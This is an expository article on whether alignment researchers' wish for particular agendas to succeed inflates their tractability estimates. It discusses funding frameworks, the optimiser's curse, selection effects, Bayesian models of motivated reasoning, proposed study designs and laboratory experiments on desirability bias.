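# Desirability bias in researchers' estimates of which alignment agendas are tractable

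## Alignment agendas, tractability and attractiveness

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, defines AI alignment as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Alignment researchers choose among many lines of work, partly by estimating which ones can succeed. They are seldom neutral about this, because people tend to work on what they enjoy and think important, and after some years their reputations depend on it. Psychologists use the term desirability bias, or wishful thinking, for cases where wanting an outcome unjustifiably raises people's estimates of its likelihood. If alignment researchers are prone to this bias, they will overestimate the chances of the work they most want to succeed, and those mistaken estimates will guide funding and career choices.

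### Agendas

An alignment agenda is a sustained line of research meant to make AI systems do what people intend, with its own methods and its own idea of success. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field from the group Arb Research, lists dozens, including the five described here. Interpretability researchers break a trained model into components and work out what each one computes. In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question in front of a human or a weaker model, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge look for ways to decode what a model internally represents as true, even when its output is false. Agent foundations researchers try to make concepts such as agency and optimisation precise enough, philosophically and mathematically, to support a plan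 for aligning a superintelligent system. In automated alignment research, AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and analyse the results.

When a researcher estimates an agenda's chances, what she is estimating depends on what success would look like for that agenda. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes this for debate. During training, two very capable systems argue about a question, a human judges the argument, and the training process rewards the systems accordingly. If the set-up favours honest argument, the systems may learn to be honest. This works only if certain assumptions hold, including that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives reasons both to doubt and to accept that assumption. People rely on prior beliefs and intuitions, which an advanced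 system could learn to exploit, but the human judges did correct their judgments through debate, while the weaker models did not. An estimate of debate's chances is therefore partly an estimate of how reliable its human judges are.

Researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim for. Some want to reverse-engineer a model's internal algorithms. Others, who call their approach pragmatic interpretability, want lightweight tools that help with particular safety problems. A researcher could consistently give complete reverse-engineering a 5% chance of success and useful tools an 80% chance, so if she reports only that "interpretability looks promising", readers can't tell which goal she means.

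### Three meanings of tractability

Even when people agree on what success would look like, they use "tractability" for three different quantities: the chance that an agenda ever succeeds, the progress that more funding would bring, and the chance that a particular researcher will make progress on it.

Funders mostly care about what further money would buy. Their standard scheme rates a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's *Cause Selection* informally defines importance as how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply, neglectedness as how little attention other funders give it, and tractability as whether there are clear ways for a funder to contribute to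 significant progress.

Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these into quantities in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, uses his version:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

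Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves good done per extra dollar. If the world spends $10 million a year on an agenda, another $1 million is a 10% increase. If that increase would solve 0.5% of the problem, tractability is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.05, and the extra million does half as much good as solving 1% of the problem.

80,000 Hours scores tractability by asking what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling direct effort. The scale is logarithmic, with 8 points for all of it, 6 for a tenth and 4 for a hundredth. The organisation usually finds tractability harder to score than the other two factors, because the scorer has to predict how future work will go. When a solution needs new techniques, the scores usually come from judgement calls, ideally from a survey of experts. Alignment does need new techniques, and the available experts are largely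 the people who work on the agendas being scored.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) also describes a quirk in this definition. Let X be the share of the problem solved and W the work done so far. If returns are logarithmic, X = a log W, then every doubling of effort produces the same progress, and tractability stays at a as the field grows. But one more researcher adds only about a/W, so she contributes one-fiftieth as much to a field of 500 people as to a field of ten, even though both fields have the same tractability score. If returns are linear instead, the score rises as more people join, though few people would say the problem had become more tractable.

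Their alternative is to separate how easy the whole problem is from how easy the next step is. Let W₀ be the total work a full solution would take and X₀ the value of X at that point. Then

progress per extra unit of work = (X₀ ÷ W₀) × leverage

where X₀ ÷ W₀ measures the overall easiness of the problem, and leverage is how much easier progress is now than on average over the whole job. Take one problem that needs 100 researcher-years in all. Fifty of those years have gone by and have solved 90% of it, so the last 10% will take the other fifty, at 0.2% a year. A second problem needs 1,000 researcher-years, but nobody has yet done its easy parts, and the next year of work would solve 0.5%. The 100-year problem is ten times easier overall, and a funder with one salary to give should still expect more progress from the 1,000-year one.

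Overall easiness is closely related to the chance of eventual success, but the two differ when a problem may have no solution, however much work goes into it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the same scheme, argues that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose, usually by a factor of less than 100, whereas causes can easily differ 300-fold in scale. It allows exceptions, including problems for which no feasible plan of attack exists. The logarithmic curve is no guide to such problems, and some alignment agendas may be among them.

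A researcher's chance of making progress depends as much on her as on the agenda. 80,000 Hours calls this personal fit, treats it separately from the other factors, and notes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. The invented figures below, for an engineer choosing between three projects, show how much the rankings can differ.

| Project | Chance it ever succeeds | Share of the problem that $10 million would solve in two years | Chance this engineer gets a useful result in two years |
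|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical theory of agents | 30% | 1% | 2% |
| Tools for reading a model's internals | 20% | 4% | 40% |
| Debate experiments with human judges | 10% | 7% | 25% |

Three colleagues could each call a different project the most tractable and all be right, because each project ranks first in one sense of the word. The theory might succeed after decades, but few people can do the work, so more money would do little to speed it up. The debate experiments are cheap and nobody has run most of them, though the method may fail on systems far more capable than their judges. The third project involves building tools, which the engineer is good at.

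Tractability is best defined as the progress that a stated amount of money or work would bring over a stated period. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), for example, specified $10 million over two years. The date of the estimate also matters, because AI agents are changing what a given sum can buy. The AI company Anthropic has built a team of research agents that work on a problem in parallel, and says that thousands of them could in principle compress months of human research into hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents of this type worked on familiar faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one at a time. Starting them from human-written ideas did not improve their results. A 2024 estimate of what $10 million would achieve on such well-defined problems is probably too low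 by now, though a 2024 estimate for agent foundations may still be about right.

### What draws a researcher to an agenda

Attractiveness is whatever makes a researcher favour an agenda apart from evidence that it works. It has three parts. The first is the good the agenda would do if it succeeded. The second is her taste, such as whether she likes the mathematics, the engineering or the people involved. The third is her stake in the agenda, since she may have money, a career, a reputation or past effort tied to its standing.

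In most people, these three attractions coincide, because someone who enjoys a problem and thinks it important will usually work on it and so acquire a stake in it. An invented case can separate them. Ruth trained as a logician and has spent six years in interpretability, where she leads a team of four and has a grant up for renewal. She believes that eliciting latent knowledge would do more good than anything else in the field, because an overseer who could read off what a model knows would no longer depend on its honesty. She reads agent foundations papers for pleasure. A funder asks her how much progress $2 million over three years would bring on each of the three agendas. If the value of success biases her judgment, her estimate for latent knowledge will be too high. If her taste does, her estimate for agent foundations will be too high, and if her stake does, her estimate for interpretability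 will be. A colleague drawn to interpretability for all three reasons might overestimate its progress because of any of them, and nobody could tell which from her answer.

Ruth's attraction to agent foundations can partly justify a higher estimate, depending on what the funder asked. 80,000 Hours warns that a person who finds an area totally demotivating will have almost no impact there, so Ruth's liking for agent foundations is evidence about how well she would do in it. An agenda that many people value will also draw money and talent, which raises its chance of eventually succeeding. But neither point is much evidence about what a competent team that Ruth has never met could achieve with $2 million. Her own wishes are least relevant to that estimate, so it is the best place to look for bias.

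Value is a special case because the funder's scheme already counts it under importance. Suppose one agenda would do ten times as much good as another if solved, and the two are equally tractable. The scheme should then give the first a tenfold advantage. If the prospect of that good also leads the estimator to double their estimate of its tractability, the funder will see a twentyfold advantage and have no way of telling that value was counted twice. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a doubling adds only about 0.6 points, and the organisation treats any gap of 3 points or less as a close call, so the error would rarely change a choice between, say, malaria and AI safety. But it could easily decide which of two alignment agendas of similar importance gets a grant.

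Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) observes that philanthropists tend to pick causes out of familiarity or emotional connection, and acknowledges that without the connection some might give much less, or nothing. Similarly, researchers without enthusiasm for their agendas might make less optimistic estimates of tractability, but they might also do less work.

### What depends on the estimates

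Judgments of feasibility help decide who gets funded to do alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute runs with companies and charities. Assessors rated more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and rejected about seven in eight at this first stage. They took 101 forward to a full application, and 60 won grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Expert opinion also reaches funders through published lists of priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries,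 and one of its stated purposes is to inform research funding.

Researchers make the same bets with their own time. According to Anthropic, working on well-specified problems takes time away from the vaguer and riskier bets that most need human judgment. If AI agents take over the well-specified problems, human researchers will spend more of their time on the vague ones, where there is the least evidence to check a tractability estimate against.

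An overoptimistic estimate does limited harm if it is soon corrected. That was possible in the experiments on familiar faults, because the researchers chose benchmarks in advance that settled whether a fix worked. Much alignment work has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on hard-to-supervise tasks will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents do it, and that this could produce a persuasive safety case for a badly misaligned system. UK AISI adds that methods that work on today's models may not work on future ones. An agenda aimed at systems more capable than any that exist can therefore look promising, and keep attracting students and grants, for years before it can be tested on those systems. By then the money will have been spent, and the systems may already be in use.

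Attraction to an agenda may raise a researcher's estimate of the progress that a stated amount of work would bring, even when the evidence is the same. No published study appears to have tested this directly in alignment researchers or measured the size of the effect. The available evidence comes from laboratory forecasts, scientists in other fields, and AI researchers' predictions about their own field.

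## Desirability bias and the effects that resemble it

A survey showing that alignment researchers are most hopeful about their own agendas would not prove wishful thinking, because at least six other things can produce the same pattern, and some of them involve no mistake. Researchers may choose agendas because they expect them to work, and optimists may be more likely to enter the field. Researchers also know more about their own agenda and work harder on it. They may misjudge how long the work will take, or have started from different beliefs.

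### What counts as desirability bias

In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) count an estimate as showing desirability bias only if the wish itself raised it. A researcher shows the bias only if she would have given a lower estimate on the same evidence had she not cared about the answer. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, a study of how people revise their estimates of risks, uses Krizan and Windschitl's benchmark of a "dispassionate thinker", who is not swayed by desire, and compares real people's revisions with simulated ones. Outside a laboratory, the bias is hard to measure because nobody can observe the estimate a dispassionate version of an alignment researcher would have given.

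Desirability bias applies only to forecasts, while motivated reasoning covers any judgment that a person's wishes distort, such as deciding that a test was invalid after doing badly on it. Forecasts differ because the forecaster may later find out that she was wrong. Krizan and Windschitl note that this can push estimates down, because people sometimes lower their expectations to brace for disappointment, or avoid voicing hope for fear of jinxing the result. A researcher who badly wants her agenda to succeed could therefore be too pessimistic about it.

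Overoptimism alone does not establish desirability bias. People underestimate how long their tax returns will take and overestimate how long their romances will last, but ignorance and muddled reasoning can cause such errors without desire. Someone may underestimate her risk of a disease because she doesn't know the risk factors. Similarly, a researcher may overestimate debate's chances of success because she missed a paper in which it failed.

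A correlation between preferences and expectations is not enough to show desirability bias either. Voters tend to expect their own candidate to win, but what they know about the candidate may explain both why they like her and why they expect her to win, and some voters switch to whoever looks likely to win. Adjusting for how much each voter knows does not solve the problem, because what they know matters too. A voter who has learned that a candidate is thoughtful will like her more and expect more of her than a voter who has learned that she is impetuous, though each knows one fact. The same applies to two alignment researchers who have each read ten interpretability papers, if one read mostly about successes and the other mostly about failures.

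The definition is also hard to apply to researchers' estimates of their own agendas. Krizan and Windschitl restrict it to outcomes that the forecaster does not expect to influence, such as the weather on a wedding day, but researchers influence how their agendas turn out. A person with some control over an outcome can reasonably assume that she will work for it, so her optimism partly reflects confidence in her abilities and willingness to make an effort. The definition therefore fits best when researchers estimate what another team would achieve.

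### Choosing the agenda that looks best

A researcher's hopes and forecast can agree even though the forecast came first. A student might spend a year reading about every agenda, conclude that debate has the best chance, join a debate team, and only then start to care whether debate succeeds.

Even if researchers make only random errors, choosing the agenda they rate highest is enough to make them overoptimistic about it. Suppose five agendas each have a 30% chance of reaching a stated goal in ten years, and nobody knows the chances are equal. Each researcher estimates all five, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 20% and 40%. Each researcher then joins the agenda with her highest estimate and does not correct for having picked the highest.

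The largest of five such errors is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above zero, or about 12 points. She therefore rates her own agenda at about 42%. Her five errors average out to zero, so the other four agendas share a shortfall of 12 points, and she rates them at about 27%. The gap grows with the number of agendas she compares:

| Agendas compared | Average estimate for her own | Average estimate for each of the others |
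|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 24% |
| 5 | 42% | 27% |
| 10 | 45% | 28% |

In the five-agenda case, a survey would show every group rating its own work about 15 points above everyone else's, and every group would be wrong, even though desire played no part. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Whoever picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick an overestimate. If the errors were half as large, the gap would also be half as large.

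A careful researcher would correct for this by moving her estimates towards the average. How far to move them depends on how much the agendas' true chances differ. If she knew that all five were equal, she would move every estimate to 30%. If those chances varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as her errors, she should move each estimate halfway. Someone who skips this step has made a statistical mistake, and urging her to set her hopes aside would not fix it.

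Real researchers read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If one exciting result made them all overrate the same agenda, many would join it, and those who didn't would still overrate it. A comparison of insiders with outsiders would then show little difference, even though the whole field was too optimistic about its most popular agenda.

### Who enters the field

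People in the five-agenda example sort themselves by their mistakes, but people can also sort themselves by temperament. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless has little reason to work on it, and someone who loses hope can leave. A survey of those who remain will show more optimism than a survey of equally well-informed people chosen at random, even though nobody has become more optimistic.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this argument to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. In its model, a person's view depends on her knowledge of AI and on other things, such as her general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter AI research, and AI researchers who think human-level intelligence is within reach are more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Both AI researchers and AGI specialists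 should therefore predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if given the same knowledge.

The evidence comes from the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers were more optimistic than people outside the field, although those samples were small and hard to classify. AI Impacts infers from the first gap that selection probably accounts for at most roughly two decades of the difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. The data are old, so the difference may have changed.

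AI Impacts adds that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. AGI researchers may have expected earlier dates because they understood the problem better, in which case everyone else should have moved their estimates towards theirs. AI Impacts also names wishful thinking and the planning fallacy as possible causes, so the two-decade gap could reflect a large desirability bias or none at all.

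Sorting causes a problem only when predictions are combined and some groups are overrepresented. If every group were counted in proportion to its size, the optimists in one would balance the pessimists in another, but some groups speak far more often than others. Of the 41 statements in the dataset made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, and AI Impacts concludes that averages of such predictions are roughly decades too early. A funder who asks only interpretability researchers about interpretability has the same problem on a smaller scale.

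### What insiders know and do

Insiders also have better information. An interpretability researcher may have seen a dozen unpublished results, and if they are good, her estimate of 40% may be more accurate than an outsider's 25%. But inside knowledge can also be discouraging, because people who build a tool learn where it breaks. If knowledge were the only difference between the groups, insiders would be more pessimistic than outsiders about some agendas and more optimistic about others. If a survey found insiders more optimistic about every agenda, there would have to be another explanation, which could simply be that the discouraged insiders had left.

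Effort makes success more likely, and a researcher can include its effect in her estimate without being biased. Suppose a debate experiment has a 30% chance of working if a typical team runs it, but a 50% chance if one particular researcher does, because she will spend her weekends recruiting better judges. She puts the chance of success at 50%, while a colleague who assumes a typical team puts it at 30%, and both are right. Much of the apparent disagreement would disappear if everyone were asked about the same team.

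The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, even when similar work has run late before. It can affect estimates of tractability because they cover a stated period. Suppose Ruth, the interpretability lead from the earlier example, plans four stages of nine months each and tells her funder that she will finish in three years. If each stage takes 15 months, she will have completed two stages by then and be partway through the third. She may have pictured each step going smoothly and left out the staff who quit and the code that had to be rewritten. Wanting to finish could encourage this, but she could make the same mistake without it. Asking her to estimate a task she has no wish to see finished early, such as handing the team over to a rival, would help check this. If she underestimates that task by as much, desire is probably not the cause.

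### Different starting beliefs

People who see the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions if they began with different beliefs. In Bayesian terms, each person has a prior, the probability she gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and she revises it according to how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The prior also affects how far she trusts a source. *Reasoning about climate change*, a study of politically motivated reasoning, notes that when a report contradicts much of what a person knows, she can rationally conclude that the source is unreliable. An agent foundations researcher who doubts a striking interpretability result and an interpretability researcher who accepts it may both be judging the source reasonably, given their different priors.

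People start from very different framings of the alignment problem. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay about bias in the field, compares two writers on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith broke the path to disaster into six steps, all of which must happen, and in 2022 estimated the risk at about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares instead listed three conditions that must all hold for things to go well, thought each unlikely, and put the risk above 90%. Much of the difference comes from how each of them set up the problem. Without wanting either answer, a reader with no strong views could give each of Carlsmith's steps a 60% chance and get a risk of about 5%, then give each of Soares's conditions a 45% chance and get a risk of about 91%. People who start from different framings will also disagree about which agendas address the real problem.

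The political scientist Andrew Little proved in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025) that it can be impossible to tell the two apart. If an observer has only a stand-in for people's motives, such as their political party, and does not know their prior beliefs, then every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no motive and a different prior whose observable beliefs are identical. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain less formally in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that someone who is confident because she wants to be responds to news much like someone whose confidence comes from real earlier information.

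The algebra behind the result is short. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, an early draft, models a motivated person as balancing two aims, staying close to what the evidence supports and believing what she likes. Her belief in outcome i comes out as

belief in i = qᵢe^(vᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ qⱼe^(vⱼ)

where qᵢ is the probability that a dispassionate thinker would give the outcome and vᵢ is how much she likes believing in it. The division only makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the prior in place of q and the likelihood of the evidence in place of e^v. In this model, then, a wish does exactly what a piece of evidence would do. When there are just two outcomes, success and failure, it multiplies the odds of success by a fixed number.

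Mina, a hypothetical researcher, initially gives an agenda a 20% chance of success. The published evidence multiplies the odds by 1.7, raising her estimate to 30%. Her wish for the agenda to succeed multiplies the odds by 1.7 again, and she reports 42%. Tom, another hypothetical researcher, has no preference, but he started at 30%, so the same evidence brings him to 42% as well. Then an important experiment fails and halves the odds, and both estimates drop to 27%. As long as Mina's wish stays equally strong, their estimates will keep matching however much evidence arrives, and nobody who sees only the estimates can tell which researcher is biased.

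In alignment, the usual proxy for a researcher's motive is the agenda they work on. A survey that records only affiliations and estimates therefore cannot establish desirability bias, however many people answer it, and neither can the correlations in existing surveys of the field.

Differences in priors can still reflect irrationality or bias. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that a process shouldn't be called fully rational if two equally intelligent people end up disagreeing because of which evidence and which friends they happened to encounter first. Desirability bias can also shape the prior itself, as it would have if Tom's 30% came from years of hoping. Adjusting statistically for priors would then remove some of the effect that a study was meant to measure.

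### Three designs that could separate the causes

Researchers could assign people to agendas at random, measure their beliefs before and after they join, or score their forecasts against results. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Explanation | People assigned to agendas at random | Estimates after joining, compared with before | Forecasts scored against results |
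|---|---|---|---|
| Desire that comes with a stake | Rate their own agenda higher | Rise | Too high |
| Choosing the agenda that looks best | No gap | High already, with no further rise | Too high |
| Optimists entering the field | No gap between agendas | High already, with no further rise | Too high, if the optimism is unfounded |
| Better knowledge | Gap in either direction | Move in either direction | More accurate than outsiders' |
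| Extra effort | Rate their own team higher, but not other teams | Rise for their own team only | Accurate |
| Planning fallacy | Expect their own projects to finish too soon | Become too optimistic once the plans are their own | Dates too early |
| Different priors | No gap on average | Different already | Depends on whose priors were right |

Random assignment is the strongest of these designs because people's earlier beliefs can't affect where they are placed. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars of political reasoning now mostly agree that a valid test has to manipulate people's desires experimentally, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Experimenters have randomly assigned people to sides in bargaining exercises and debating competitions, and their beliefs tended to move towards their assigned side. A training programme for new alignment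 researchers could similarly use a lottery to place applicants who would be content with any of several agendas. In the five-agenda example, placing about 40 people this way would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of five points.

The lottery would not remove the effect of knowledge, since people learn most about the agenda they land in. Little and Nunnari got round this problem by varying when people learned which side they were on. They randomly assigned participants to argue for or against real US ballot propositions. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against it. Among those who learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone ended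 up with the same kind of information, and the order in which it arrives should not affect a rational learner's conclusions. The larger difference therefore suggests that knowing their side changed how people took in what they read, though order can also affect memory for other reasons.

In a companion experiment, the experimenters varied which party's politicians endorsed a proposition and did not ask participants to argue. Participants found reasons that matched their own party's position more persuasive, which many observers would call motivated reasoning, but it made no difference whether they saw the endorsement before or after the reasons. So if interpretability researchers find interpretability papers more convincing than their colleagues do, that alone is weak evidence of bias. An alignment version of the experiment could give new researchers the same packet of papers on all five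 agendas, tell half of them their placement before they read it and half afterwards, and then ask for tractability estimates.

A lottery is also limited because it gives people a stake in an agenda but doesn't change how much good the agenda would do if it succeeded, and it may not change their taste for the work. If those factors, rather than the stake, distort estimates, a lottery could show no effect even if the bias were large. Testing the effect of value would require varying how valuable success appears while keeping the evidence on feasibility the same.

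Measuring beliefs before and after people join is easier to arrange, because nobody has to give up their choice of agenda. A programme could ask applicants for estimates on every agenda before they apply and repeat the questions a year later. In the five-agenda example, the first round would already show the gap between 42% and 27%, so choice could not explain any further rise. If the researchers made new estimates with new errors, the gap would disappear, because the overestimate that drew each of them in would not recur. However, the first measurement would include any enthusiasm they had before joining, which would look like an ordinary prior.

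Knowing people's earlier beliefs only partly solves Little's problem. To say that someone's estimate rose too far, an observer must know how far the year's evidence should have moved it, and for most research results nobody knows that. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), by the economist Michael Thaler, avoids this difficulty through its experimental design. Participants first gave their median guess at a number, meaning that they considered the truth equally likely to lie above or below it. They then received a message that the truth lay above their guess, or that it lay below, and judged whether the message was true. Their priors therefore gave them no reason to trust one message more than the other, but they tended to trust the messages that moved them towards what they wanted to believe.

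The method would transfer well to alignment. An interpretability researcher could give her median guess for the share of planted faults that a new tool detected in a finished but unpublished trial. She would then receive a message, from a source she knows is sometimes wrong, that the true share is higher or lower than her guess. If she and her colleagues regularly trusted "higher" more than "lower", while researchers with no stake in the tool trusted both equally, neither their priors nor their knowledge would easily explain the difference.

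Scoring forecasts against results shows whether estimates are wrong, which matters most to a funder, but it is less useful for finding out why. In the five-agenda example, researchers who give their own agenda a 42% chance of success will see it succeed 30% of the time, and their scores will look the same as those of people whose hopes had biased their estimates. Scoring is better for testing the claim that insiders know more. If insiders and outsiders forecast the same outcomes and the insiders are more accurate, their optimism was at least partly justified. Scoring would help most if a lottery assigned researchers to agendas, because the way they chose an agenda could not then explain why they overestimated its results.

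The main obstacle is the small number of outcomes. With 100 independent results, chance would rarely make a true rate of 30% look like 42%. But if 100 researchers forecast the same five agendas, their forecasts can be scored against only five results, some of which may take decades to arrive. A useful scoring exercise would need questions about many smaller outcomes with deadlines, such as whether a named tool will detect a planted fault by the end of the year. It would then measure bias about those outcomes rather than about the agenda as a whole.

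## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome raises its forecast

Psychologists can test for desirability bias by giving people a reason to want an outcome, such as a small prize, and checking whether their forecasts shift towards it. Krizan and Windschitl reviewed half a century of such experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). Wanting an outcome makes people much more likely to say it will happen, but has a smaller and less consistent effect on the probability they give it.

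### The marked-card task

In 1951 the psychologist R. W. Marks told children what share of the cards in a pack had pictures on them. Drawing a picture won the child a point with some packs and lost a point with others. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture. When only a tenth of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Two years later F. W. Irwin tried the task on undergraduates, using marked cards, and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

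Critics suspected that participants were saying what they hoped rather than what they believed, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Later experimenters paid people for accuracy or urged them to be accurate, and the effect stayed about as large. The effect was also usually the same whether the participant or the experimenter picked the card, so participants probably did not imagine they could influence the draw.

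Krizan and Windschitl limited their meta-analysis to experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. They found 17 reports of such experiments.

| Event | What people gave | Samples | People | Pooled effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Outcome prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | Likelihood judgment | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
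| Contests and other real-world events | Likelihood judgment | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An outcome prediction names what will happen, such as "it will be a marked card", while a likelihood judgment gives a probability or a degree of confidence. The odds that people predicted a card were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it, so if they predict an unwanted card half the time, they predict a wanted one 69% of the time. In the same games, wanting a card had practically no effect on the probability they gave it. In one exception, participants could win a hamburger by drawing the right card out of ten. The experimenters had made half of them hungry, and the hungry ones were more confident of drawing the right card.

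Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence for the bias "surprisingly thin" because only the marked-card result had held up across laboratories, and it concerned only people's predictions of which outcome would occur in events of pure chance. Some experimenters had asked people to bet instead, and most found that people bet more on the outcomes they wanted, but this may be just because people dislike betting against themselves.

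The few experiments on less artificial events had mixed results. Price randomly split students into two teams for a darts contest, and members of each team rated its chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Klein offered students $15 if a particular contestant won a dot-counting contest, and they became too optimistic only if they had first heard the result of the opening round. Bar-Hillel and Budescu offered lottery tickets that depended on movements in the Dow Jones index and found no effect. In a trivia contest, Krizan and Windschitl found that people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, as if they overlooked that hard questions would also be hard for the opponent.

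The near-zero effect on probabilities in card games is weak evidence about research forecasts, because a participant told that half the cards are marked can repeat "50%" whatever she hopes for. Nobody can give researchers the probability that an alignment agenda will succeed. The effect of 0.20 from contests and other real-world events is therefore more relevant, though it rests on only five samples with very different results.

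### Biased guessing

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, attributed the difference between the two kinds of forecast to what they call biased guessing. Suppose a deck has four cards marked Z and six marked Y, and a participant will get $1 if the experimenter draws a Z. She correctly judges that Z has a 40% chance. When the experimenter asks her to predict the card, either answer could easily be wrong, so she feels she is guessing. Guessing Z is consistent with the odds she knows, so she guesses the card she wants. If the experimenter asks her for a probability instead, she doesn't have to guess and answers 40%.

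Other explanations were possible. Wanting a Z might make four cards in ten seem like more to a participant, or it might make her need less evidence before she says "Z". In the older studies, experimenters might also have given hints, because they knew which card paid and asked for the prediction aloud.

Windschitl and colleagues tested these explanations in five experiments with 15 to 54 students each. A computer told participants which card paid, and the experimenter did not know, so could not give hints. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct answer and separately won or lost a dollar depending on the draw. Some participants instead answered trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion is louder, and would win or lose a dollar if a particular answer was true.

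| Task | When the outcome would win $1 | When it would lose $1 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next card | 68.7% | 38.0% | 30.7 |
| The same task, second experiment | 66.7% | 40.7% | 26.0 |
| Answer ordinary trivia questions | 57.9% | 52.3% | 5.6 |
| Answer nearly impossible trivia questions | 48.3% | 30.8% | 17.5 |
| Name a card already drawn | 72.3% | 37.7% | 34.6 |
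| Rate the likelihood of a card already drawn | 52.8% | 47.8% | 5.0 |

The last row gives average likelihood ratings, and the other rows give how often people chose the outcome. The gaps of 5.6 and 5.0 points were small enough to be due to chance.

The trivia results count against the idea that desire distorts the evidence or lowers the threshold for saying yes. Half-remembered facts about whales should be easier to distort than a count of cards, yet the effect almost disappeared. According to the guessing account, someone who knows enough to lean slightly towards the lion would contradict herself by answering "blue whale". The effect returned when people had no relevant knowledge, such as when they were asked which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. When the experimenters later asked for probabilities on these questions, participants answered 50% for 71% of them, and the money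 did not affect their answers.

In the last experiment, 44 students gave two ratings for each card draw, a statistical assessment and a hunch. Money affected the hunches but not the assessments, although the hunches were less biased than the predictions in the earlier experiments.

A hopeful guess of this kind is not strictly desirability bias, because the person's judged probability has not risen. A researcher who announces that her agenda will work may privately give it a 40% chance, and a funder would get a more accurate answer by asking her for the probability.

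### When knowledge is missing

Unlike in card draws, much of the uncertainty in research comes from missing knowledge. For example, whether an interpretability tool will find the faults planted in a model depends partly on luck, but also on facts about the model that nobody yet knows. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues built two tasks that mix chance (aleatory uncertainty) with missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

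In the first task, 53 students predicted races between toy cars. Each student was on the blue or the yellow team and earned points towards a snack when that team's car won. Students could handle the two cars before each race but not push them. When the cars looked equally fast, students predicted a yellow win 75% of the time if they were on the yellow team and 43% if they were on the blue team. When the yellow car looked clearly slower, the figures were 10% and 2%. When it looked clearly faster, they were 85% and 83%, a difference that could be due to chance.

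The bias was about the same on smooth tracks as on courses full of bumps and posts, where the slower car sometimes won. The researchers had expected more bias on the obstacle courses because any prediction there would feel more like a guess. Adding even more obstacles in a later study made no difference.

In the second task, 256 online participants saw two grids of coloured squares for four seconds. They predicted which of two robots would win by having more squares of a given colour, and had to do a tedious spelling exercise whenever their own robot lost. In one version, the computer counted every square, so participants were uncertain only because they had no time to count. Wanting a robot to win still shifted predictions by about 13 percentage points. In the other version, the computer counted one randomly chosen section of each grid, and the shift was about 20 points.

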